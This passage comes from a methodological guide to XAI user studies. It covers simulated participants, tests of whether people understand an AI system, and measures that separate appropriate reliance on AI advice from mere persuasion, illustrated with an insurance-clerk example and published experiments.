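- Identity essentialization: treating a demographic label in a prompt as if everyone in that group thought alike.
- Substitution: treating models as a primary source of evidence about the human mind.

Not all of these fallacies would spoil an XAI study. If a model's answers reliably matched people's, a team that only wanted to predict those answers could use it whether or not it has a mind. The fallacy of the average human is a more practical problem. Developers train models to be accurate, while XAI researchers need to know how people misread explanations, get tired and skip them. A language model does not find a long explanation tedious, so it is a poor test of any theory about effort. As models improve, they may become even less like ordinary participants. The substitution fallacy is the hardest to overcome, because a team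 has to collect human data to check the simulation's accuracy, which defeats the purpose of replacing people.

Hullman and colleagues see a way to use both in a confirmatory study, which they call statistical calibration. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(average of many simulated answers) + (average of human answer minus simulated answer, for people with both).

Suppose simulated clerks catch 50% of the errors overall. A sample of 100 real clerks catches 38%, while simulations of the same clerks catch 48%. The simulations are 10 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 40%. This correction removes the bias if the 100 clerks represent the population. The simulations can also make the estimate more precise, but the gain is likely to be modest. If simulated and human answers correlate at 0.5, then even with unlimited simulations and the best weighting, 100 people give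 an estimate about as precise as 133 people would without simulations.

### Piloting materials with simulated participants

Simulated participants are easier to defend as a way to find faults in a study before anyone takes part, because an ambiguous question is defective no matter who discovers the ambiguity. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that gives a draft study to 50 simulated people with different backgrounds and searches their reasoning for misreadings. The tool found that a survey on women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia asked people who had said they owned no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher running the survey had recently fixed similar problems in the field.

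Hazra and colleagues compared the tool's criticisms of one survey with those from six Prolific participants and from a chatbot that only read the draft. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average quality was 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for the chatbot and 1.53 for the participants. The tool also found 49 moderate or serious faults that the chatbot missed, while the chatbot found 11 that the tool missed. But four of the tool's developers gave the ratings, and the chatbot was an older model than the one that wrote the tool's criticisms. The result supports asking a language model for criticism, but is weaker evidence that the simulated people are needed.

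In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the 12 social scientists who tried a similar tool likewise valued it for prototyping studies but stressed that simulated results cannot replace evidence from people.

The insurer could use simulated participants to check whether its instructions explain the hospital rule clearly and whether "late" could be misread as referring to the wrong date. It would still need a pilot with people to find out how many errors they catch when they are shown no reasons, how much they differ from one another and how long they take. Those figures determine whether 300 participants are enough.

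## How do you measure whether people understand the system?

In the insulin study, people who had read rules could name the factor behind the advice but were no better at predicting the advice. Whether they understood the system depends on which of the two a researcher counts. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, so that a study tests whether people can do the particular thing their purpose requires. They sort these abilities into six clusters, shown here for the insurance company:

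- Recognising: the clerk knows that "refuse" on the screen is advice to refuse the claim.
- Assessing: the clerk can judge whether the advice is adequate.
- Predicting: the clerk can tell what the system will advise on a new claim.
- Intervening: a claimant can change a claim so that the advice changes, or a developer can repair the system.
- Explaining: the clerk can say how the system gets from a claim to its advice.
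- Designing: a developer could specify a system that does the job. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests this.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but someone can have a harder ability without an easier one. A developer who can explain every step of the system may not know enough about insurance to assess its advice. Not every explanation should aim for the harder abilities. A claimant considering an appeal has to assess one refusal and may never need to predict another.

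People may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, so any single test of understanding is open to doubt. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) separates "knowing how" from "knowing that", and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) uses a similar distinction to argue that a person who can reproduce a model's behaviour need not understand it. Researchers can reduce the doubt by using cases that participants have not seen before and by combining tests that people would need different shortcuts to pass without understanding.

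### Five tests and their shortcuts

| Test | What the clerk sees | What counts as correct | Score from guessing | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new claim without the advice | Predicting the system's advice | 50%, if half the advice is to pay | Work out the right decision and assume the system agrees |
| Naming the decisive factor | A new claim and four facts about it | Picking the fact that decided the advice | 25% | Pick what usually matters in insurance |
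| What-if question | A claim, the advice and a change to the claim | Predicting the advice after the change | 50%, if half the changes alter it | Assume that only large changes matter |
| Stating the rule | An open question | Describing the rule, as judged by coders | Close to 0% | Repeat the wording of the explanation |
| Spotting errors | A claim and the advice | Saying whether the advice is right | 50%, if right and wrong advice count equally | Decide the claim alone and ignore the system |

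The guessing scores depend on the mix of cases, since a clerk who always predicts "pay" is right whenever the system advises payment. They are also averages, so some people who guess will score higher by luck. On 20 questions with two equally likely answers, about 6% of guessers get at least 14 right and about 2% get at least 15. A team that wants to identify which individuals understood the system should therefore require at least 15 correct answers or ask more questions.

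To score participants' answers about which factor was decisive, researchers need to know the correct answer. Feature attributions are a poor source for it because they may misrepresent the model. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) uses a better source, the effect of removing a step from a language model's written reasoning. Participants read the reasoning and choose which one of four earlier steps would change a later step if removed.

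What-if questions can ask people either to predict the effect of an edit or to make the edit themselves. In the counterfactual simulation test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited input. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), participants had to change one attribute of a wine or mushroom as little as possible so that the AI would put it in the other class. Making the edit is closer to intervening, but the score expected from guessing is no longer obvious. A team can estimate it by having a computer make random edits. *Rules or Weights?* also counted any edit that switched the class as correct, however large, so participants could improve their chances by dragging the slider further than necessary.

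Open-ended answers need at least two coders who do not know which condition each answer came from. The coders also need a rule for partial answers, since someone who writes only "late claims" may or may not know about the 90-day limit.

### Understanding the explanation

People can misread an explanation by assuming it covers more than it does. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested for this with 316 people and a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One group of explanations listed how much each factor contributed to an applicant's score. Participants answered ten questions, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation". That was the correct answer to six of the questions, including one about whether a factor was the most important for all applicants.

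People who saw only this explanation and a brief note about it got 49.3% right. Those who had practised with a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation did not cover got 61.5%, and those whose chatbot also supplied another explanation that answered the question got 76.0%. The chatbot was not available during the test, so participants had to apply what they had learned. Chatbot users also spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, and the extra time may have helped.

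A participant who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, more than the first group and nearly as much as the second. We therefore can't tell from the overall score whether people know the limits of an explanation or have become cautious about everything. Xuan and colleagues also scored the answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as any study with a "cannot tell" option should.

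### Traps in the design

The most basic mistake is to show participants an explanation that contains the answer. LIME, a common attribution method, can display the model's predicted probability next to the contributions of the features, so a participant in a forward simulation test only has to read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases they had seen explained. In their own experiments, Hase and Bansal used new cases and removed the explanations during forward simulation. They could keep the explanation in their what-if test because it concerned the original input, not the edited one.

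Another problem with hiding the explanation is that people may forget what they learned. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples and could not look back at them, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. Rawshan and colleagues measured the effect of memory by having 340 participants predict an AI's classifications, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes without it. People who had learned from decision rules correctly predicted the AI's wine classifications 74.8% of the time with the rules in view and 63.9% without them. For mushrooms, the figures were 78.7% and 63.9%. People who had learned from numerical weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, and their accuracy from memory on wines was 72.3%, higher than the rules group's.

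So whether rules or weights seem better can depend on whether participants are allowed to look at them during the test. A test from memory is too strict if clerks will have the reason on the screen at work, but if the company wants them to learn from the reasons how the system behaves, leaving the reasons in view makes the test too easy. The results of Rawshan and colleagues also come from fairly capable readers, because another 300 people failed a check of whether they could read the interface and the explanations.

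Participants can also learn during the test. Hase and Bansal tested each person without explanations, then tested them on the same cases with explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations. But in the forward test, people had studied the same examples twice by the second round, so practice could have produced some of the improvement. Using separate groups for the two conditions avoids this problem. Feedback after each test question would also let people learn about the system from the feedback rather than the explanations.

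Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods and found modest benefits. LIME improved students' predictions about people's incomes by 11 points (p = 0.014), and showing a similar known case improved their answers to what-if questions by 10 points (p = 0.032). None of the other 18 comparisons was significant. Chance would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, and with only 32 students, the study could easily have missed real effects.

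Finally, people may answer from common sense. Suppose the insurer tests clerks on 20 claims, four of them late claims from hospital patients, which the system wrongly refuses. A clerk who knows the insurance rules and assumes that the system follows them will predict its advice correctly on the other 16. That score of 80% looks like good understanding, but the clerk doesn't know the one way in which the system departs from the rules. If ten of the 20 were late hospital claims, the same clerk would score 50%.

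Hase and Bansal used this remedy, choosing cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Participants then see a system that seems much worse than the real one, so the team should not use the same session to measure how much people rely on its advice. Rawshan and colleagues instead replaced meaningful class names such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a study in which participants estimated both a house's true price and the AI's prediction of it. When the two estimates are nearly the same, a participant who predicts the AI well may be relying only on knowledge of houses.

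### Heatmaps and image classifiers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a forward simulation study that avoids most of these problems. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs shown without explanations. The training examples stayed available during each test to reduce the load on memory.

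During training, some people also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of what generally catches the eye in a photograph. These maps contained no information about the classifier. Each person was in only one condition. Colin and colleagues screened out people who failed a practice task, a quiz or an attention check, and analysed 723 of 1,150 participants, about 30 per condition for each of three tasks.

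In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used two families of leaves that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused. In the two animal tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so that people who simply named the animal would score 50%. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests for three of the six methods.

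| Shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency (fine, noisy dots) | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad (a smoothed version) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM (coarse patches) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM worked best for the huskies and wolves, where people had to notice a large area of background. Saliency maps helped significantly with the leaves, where the classifier seemed to rely on fine details such as veins and edges, but not with the huskies and wolves. No method helped significantly with the foxes. But with 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations, so heatmaps may still help with such a task.

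The uninformative maps make the gains on the first two tasks more convincing, because extra colour on the screen did not produce them. People with uninformative maps did slightly worse than the baseline group on both animal tasks but slightly better on the leaves, so the results don't support Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

They also compared each method's faithfulness score with how much its maps helped people. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. This is a good reason not to choose a method by its faithfulness score alone. But each task had only six methods, which also differed in appearance and complexity, so the result does not show how making a single method more faithful would affect its usefulness.

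Colin and colleagues suggest that people got no help with the foxes because heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn little from knowing that the ears matter. Fel (2024) draws the same conclusion in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* and turns to explanations that name visual concepts. The evidence is suggestive, since the highlighted regions were generally more alike between the two classes of fox than between the classes in the other tasks. But one method highlighted regions of the leaves that were just as alike between classes, and it still helped people significantly.

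### Curves with misplaced colouring

Baer and colleagues varied only correctness, by shifting the colouring partly off the decisive stretch of their synthetic time series (the irregular curves described earlier). Their 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They saw the colouring on both the 20 practice curves and the 20 test curves. It couldn't give away the answer, because it only marked a place on the curve and participants still had to see whether there was a peak or a valley.

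| Overlap | People | Average correct | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy at 70% overlap was 14.6 points lower than at 100% (p < 0.001) and 8.1 points lower than at 85% (p = 0.006). The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

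Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the colouring make no difference. A steady decline would fit the averages equally well, since accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). At 70%, accuracy was only 4.4 points above guessing, so the finding that it did not drop by another ten points between 70% and 55% was almost inevitable.

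The standard deviations are more revealing than the averages. If everyone guessed, scores on 20 questions would have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, close to that of the group with 55% overlap. In the group with fully correct colouring, scores clustered either near 50% or well above it, and 23 people scored 80% or more. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Misplaced colouring reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A theory of expected effects should state which of these it predicts, and a paper should show individual scores so that readers can check.

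Of these 23 good predictors, nine described a wrong pattern, such as the curve's trend or how much it varied, and two described none. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since fewer than one in 150 people guessing would get 16 of 20 right. These people had learned something that let them predict the AI. Baer and colleagues suggest that they may have linked the shape under the colouring to a class without being able to put it into words. Some of the short answers may also have been misclassified, since two coders disagreed on 27 of the 200 before discussing them. Asking people to think aloud during the test could show what the nine were doing.

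The simulated AI was always right, so anyone who learned its rule had also learned the true rule of the task. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would notice an AI that follows a faulty rule, even if the colouring revealed that rule.

### Matching the test to the theory

People don't always need to be able to predict an AI's output to work with it effectively, although *CoAX* (2026) describes this ability as a prerequisite. A clerk who reads "the receipt is more than 90 days old" can check the date and catch a mistake without being able to predict the next piece of advice. Speith and colleagues likewise point out that people can notice a bad output they could not have foreseen.

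Combining several tests into one score for understanding is also risky, because an explanation may help with only one of them. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people causal graphs with either a direct description or a story containing the same facts. Their main analysis found no reliable difference in overall accuracy (p = 0.572). The story had its clearest advantage on one of three kinds of question, about which variables to hold constant when estimating a total effect. The study used only two questions of each kind, so this result needs to be replicated, but a team that expects such a difference should plan to test it separately.

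According to Theory A for the insurance clerk, clerks learn that the system ignores the exception for hospital patients and therefore catch more wrong advice. These two effects need separate tests. A what-if question can test whether clerks have learned about the flaw: "This late claim was refused. What would the system advise if the claimant had been in hospital?" Clerks who understand the flaw will answer "refuse", although they know that the right decision is to pay. Testing whether they catch more wrong advice requires having them judge actual advice.

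| What the theory claims about the explanation | Test that fits | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| People learn how the system will behave. | Forward simulation without the explanation | Many cases where the system departs from common sense |
| People learn which facts the system relies on. | Naming the decisive factor in new cases | Plausible wrong options and an answer key from the system itself |
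| People learn how to get a different result. | Making a change that alters the output | A guessing score from random changes and a limit on their size |
| People can tell others how the system works. | Stating the rule in their own words | A coding scheme fixed in advance and coders who don't know the conditions |
| People notice when the system is wrong. | Judging advice with the explanation in view | Separate scores for right and wrong advice, and a group without explanations |
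| People know what the explanation leaves out. | Questions with a "cannot tell" option | Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions |

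## How do you tell persuasion from help?

Van der Waa and colleagues measured persuasive power by counting how often people followed the insulin advice. People with the same count can behave very differently. Suppose two people each receive 30 pieces of advice, of which 20 are right, as in the insulin study. Person A follows all 20 right pieces and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Person B follows 16 right pieces and 8 wrong ones. Both follow 24 pieces, or 80%. But if there are only two possible answers, A decides correctly 26 times (20 right pieces followed and 6 wrong ones rejected) and B only 18 times (16 + 2).

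A team that reports accuracy as well as the number of pieces followed lets readers work out the rest. If F is the number of pieces followed, C the number of correct decisions and W the number of wrong pieces of advice, then for yes-or-no decisions

right advice followed = (F + C − W) / 2

wrong advice followed = (F − C + W) / 2.

For A, this gives (24 + 26 − 10) / 2 = 20 and (24 − 26 + 10) / 2 = 4. With three or more options, the formulas fail because a person can reject wrong advice and still pick another wrong answer.

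The formulas also work for group averages. In the insulin study, average accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with examples than without explanations, or 2.4 decisions in 30. So the average number of right pieces of advice people followed must have risen by 2.4 more than the number of wrong pieces. The examples may not have helped anyone tell right advice from wrong, however. There was twice as much right advice as wrong, so people who accepted 24 percentage points more of both kinds would show the same gain, with 4.8 extra right pieces and 2.4 extra wrong ones.

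### Deciding before and after the advice

Person A followed four wrong pieces of advice, but might have made the same mistakes without the AI. To find out, researchers can ask people for a first answer, show them the advice and let them revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used this design with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions.

Suppose A and B both start with 18 correct answers, and neither abandons an answer that the AI confirms:

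| First answer | Advice | Trials | A's final answer correct | B's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 30 | 26 | 18 |

The AI did not mislead A at all, since A had already given the same wrong answer in all four cases. It did mislead B four times, and it corrected B four times, so B ended up no better than before. Researchers calculate the common measures of reliance from counts like these:

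| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice / all decisions | 24/30 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice / first answers that conflicted with it | 8/14 = 57% | 8/14 = 57% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 4/10 = 40% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected / all right advice | 0/20 = 0% | 4/20 = 20% |
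| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice | 8/8 = 100% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept / right first answers that met wrong advice | 6/6 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% |

The agreement and switch fractions are the same for both people, so only measures that account for whether the advice was right can distinguish them.

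RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, have to be read together. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed colds, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, with advice that was wrong half the time. When the advice came from a model trained on far too many dengue cases, average RSR was 0.75 but RAIR was only 0.12. A reader who saw only the RSR would think these people were good at resisting bad advice, when they rejected most advice that contradicted them. With a model trained on balanced data, RSR was 0.58 and RAIR was 0.55.

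Both measures use only the trials in which the first answer conflicts with the advice, and there may be few of these. If a person never disagrees with wrong advice, their RSR is 0/0, which is undefined. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set the score to 50% in such cases. Pooling everyone's trials usually avoids the problem, but then people with more wrong first answers have more influence on RAIR. A team should choose between the two methods before it sees the data and include enough wrong advice to make undefined scores rare.

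### Can a first answer change the second?

When an experiment asks people to answer both before and after seeing the advice, they may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it. If they do, the team will underestimate how persuasive the explanation would be at work, where a clerk sees the advice from the start and has no earlier answer to defend.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When the AI was right and contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The researchers also simulated a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the advice, settles each disagreement. That person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. People's commitment to their first answer may explain part of the gap. A difference in skill may also contribute,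 because people who get a case wrong are probably less skilled than the average person who settles the disagreement.

The first answer may also stop being independent of the AI. In the dengue experiment, people who used the unbalanced model chose dengue more and more often over the trials, even before they saw the advice. If people learn the AI's tendencies in this way, their first answers differ from its advice less often, and a long study will underestimate its influence.

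A team that wants to show the advice immediately can use a separate group without advice as the baseline. Suppose 40% of that group disagree with the AI on a case, compared with 30% of the people who see its advice. This suggests that about a quarter of those who would have disagreed switched to the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues estimated switching this way for studies that did not collect answers before showing the advice. The estimate assumes that the advice leads nobody to abandon the AI's answer, and it cannot identify which individuals switched.

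### One name for several measures

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for classifying reliance. When a person starts with a wrong answer, receives right advice and switches to it, the traditional scheme, used in ten studies, calls this appropriate reliance. The appropriateness scheme, also used in ten, calls it correct AI reliance. The dominance scheme, used in two, is about whether technology overrides people's judgment, and calls the switch beneficial over-reliance.

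Even a single term, such as over-reliance, can have several formulas. In the traditional scheme, over-reliance covers all wrong advice that people follow. The formula in the review's appendix counts only cases where people abandon a right first answer because of the advice, and divides them by all initial disagreements. Person A's over-reliance is 40% by the first definition and 0% by the second, while person B's is 80% and 29%. Two papers could therefore report very different over-reliance for the same behaviour. The safest remedy is to publish the counts in the four-row table above, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

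Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. A team that measures only over-reliance will favour any explanation that makes people suspicious, including one that makes them reject good advice.

For numerical answers, such as an insulin dose in units, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person's answer moves divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who starts at 10 units, is advised to take 6 and settles on 7 has a weight of advice of 3/4. (The review's appendix prints this fraction upside down.) Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not show whether people should have changed their answers.

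### Sensitivity and willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two reasons for accepting advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Response bias, written c, is a general tendency to accept or reject. The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice. Then

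d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice.

Person B accepts 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so d′ is 0 and c is −0.84. Person A accepts 100% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Because z has no finite value at 100%, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of accepted advice and 1 to each total, which gives A a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of −0.88. The two people are about equally willing to accept advice, but A is better at telling right advice from wrong. A purely persuasive explanation would lower c and leave d′ unchanged, while one that helps people judge the advice would raise d′.

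Berger and colleagues apply the theory only to cases where the person and the AI disagree, so the hit rate equals RAIR and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR. Across their datasets, when the AI contradicted them, people accepted 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of 0.4 and a c of 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept either. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions, but the explanations had no consistent effect on sensitivity or bias.

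### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

A team also needs to know how much each of these weaknesses costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI. The calculation then uses four scores:

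- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the real person.
- B is the real person's score.

Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), measures the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), measures the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

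Suppose person C starts with the same 18 correct answers as A and B and ignores the AI. C finishes with 18, the same score as B, but for a different reason. Always following the AI gives 20 correct answers, so R₀ is 20. An ideal decision-maker who always knew whether the person or the AI was right would get 26.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 8/14 = 57% | 0% |
| Best possible score at that level (Rᵐ) | 26 | 18 |
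| Actual score | 18 | 18 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| Discrimination loss | 8/6 = 1.33 | 0 |

The losses add up to more than 1 because both people did worse than they would have by always following the AI. C would benefit from persuasion. B already follows the AI in the right number of cases but needs help choosing which ones.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Making people more cautious in general would therefore have helped little.

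Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. People who saw a heatmap and people who were told the AI's accuracy had similar reliance loss, but those told the accuracy had less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI would do better than they would. This is hard to accept, because the figure was the same for every review and so couldn't show which advice to doubt. A simpler explanation is that people who knew the accuracy followed the advice more often, as Lai and Tan had found. Someone who accepts all advice has no discrimination loss, however poor their judgment, because that level of reliance leaves no cases to choose between. Researchers should therefore report d′ alongside discrimination loss.

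A third reanalysis uses a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had less reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but slightly more discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer seems to have changed how much people relied on the AI without helping them recognise its mistakes.

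### What the measures show about explanations

In the first part of the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, 274 people named the birds in 12 photographs, then saw an AI's suggestions and could change their answers. The AI named seven of the birds correctly. One group saw only the suggestions. The other groups also saw a feature attribution that coloured the important pixels, two similar photographs as examples, or examples with coloured pixels. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published averages.

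| | RAIR | RSR | Gain in accuracy after advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41% | 89% | 7.2 points | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Features | 33% | 84% | 4.1 points | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Examples | 49% | 79% | 7.3 points | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Examples with features | 50% | 73% | 5.5 points | 0.6 | 0.3 |

People who saw examples, with or without coloured pixels, switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only features (99% confidence interval for the difference in RAIR: 0.3 to 32.9 points). They also gave up their own correct answers more often than people without explanations (95% interval for the difference in RSR: 1.0 to 24.6 points). This pattern fits persuasion, in which c falls but neither d′ nor accuracy rises. The result agrees with the insulin study, where examples also made people follow advice more often. However, this analysis was exploratory, and each person saw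 only five wrong suggestions.

In the second part, people had to work out the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and the examples all showed the species it had suggested, people shown examples did 34 points better than those shown features. So examples can help people identify a mistaken AI's suggestion while also making them more likely to accept it.

He et al. highlighted the five passages that most influenced the AI's answer to each logic question and found no clear improvement in appropriate reliance.

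Explanations written by language models also tend to persuade. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it came with links to sources. The supporting details argued that the answer was correct without describing how the model had reached it, and they made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than the details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones, as a helpful explanation should.

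People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. The evidence for links is stronger because the researchers controlled when they appeared. A link lets people check the explanation against something outside it.

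*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how to test for this pattern. Written explanations slightly improved appropriate reliance overall. The researchers then tested whether explanations had different effects on how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, and detected no difference (p = 0.387 in one comparison and 0.404 in the other). Such an interaction test needs a large sample, so the explanations may still have improved people's judgment slightly.

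Asking people how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for these counts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice (r = 0.425). People who used the explanations reported more reliance on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence reported less. Checking the evidence may lead people to rely less on the AI, or people who already rely on it less may check the evidence more.

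### When is persuasion desirable?

Persuasion improves decisions if people reject too much good advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. People adopted 34% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice, so they decided about 17.5 of the 34 cases correctly. They would have decided 21 correctly by always following the AI. An explanation that made them accept more advice could therefore have raised accuracy without improving their judgment.

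This average covers very different systems. The AI that judged hotel reviews was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people working alone, so people had good reason to follow it. The AI that checked news headlines was right only 52% of the time.

If p is the share of advice that is right, persuasion pays when

p × (rise in right advice followed) × (value of accepting a right piece) > (1 − p) × (rise in wrong advice followed) × (cost of accepting a wrong piece).

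Under Theory B, the explanation leads the insurance clerk to accept ten percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice. If the system is right 80% of the time, the explanation is harmful overall when accepting a piece of wrong advice loses more than four times what accepting a piece of right advice gains.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low. The hypothesis is that people will reject correct advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept wrong advice. When most advice is correct, this standard is stricter than accuracy requires, but it is sensible when errors have serious consequences.

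Even when it is useful to persuade people to follow an AI, an explanation may not be the best way to do it. Telling people how accurate the AI is can also make them follow it more, and it gives them a reason to stop if the accuracy falls, which a convincing explanation of each piece of advice does not.

### When no answer is correct

Over-reliance, RAIR, d′ and accuracy can only be calculated when a task has a correct answer. When someone asks an AI which of two job offers to accept, there may not be one. Raees and Papangelis note that much of generative AI's output raises the same problem, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for it.

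A team can still measure persuasion by randomly assigning which option the AI recommends. Suppose 55% of people choose job X when the AI recommends it and 45% choose it when the AI recommends job Y, so the advice moves the choice by 10 percentage points. If the shares become 65% and 35% when the AI also explains its recommendation, the advice moves the choice by 30 points, and the explanation has added 20. The merits of the jobs cannot account for this difference, since the same AI argues for both.

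To measure help, the team needs a standard other than correctness. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisers that agree with them to different degrees about the decision and about the values behind it. A study of explanations could use the same distinction. Participants state what matters most to them, such as pay or a short commute, before they see any advice. The team then checks whether explanations move participants more towards the job that fits those priorities than towards the other job. By this standard, explanations that move people equally towards both jobs persuade without helping.

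The standard is imperfect because a good argument can give someone a sound reason to change their priorities. The team could ask participants again a week later, without showing them the explanation, what their priorities are and whether they would still make the same choice.

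## How do you know that a questionnaire measures what it claims?

As with a person's priorities, researchers can learn about some constructs in XAI studies only by asking. These include satisfaction with an explanation, perceived understanding, and trust if the team defines it as an attitude. XAI researchers mostly follow Lee and See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. By this definition, a clerk who follows a system's advice only because a manager insists relies on the system without trusting it.

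Ratings are the wrong measure for an ability or a behaviour. The insurer can ask clerks whether they find the stated reasons clear and want to keep them, which is useful to know because clerks who dislike the reasons may stop reading them. But it needs the behavioural tests described earlier to find out whether clerks can predict the advice or catch its errors.

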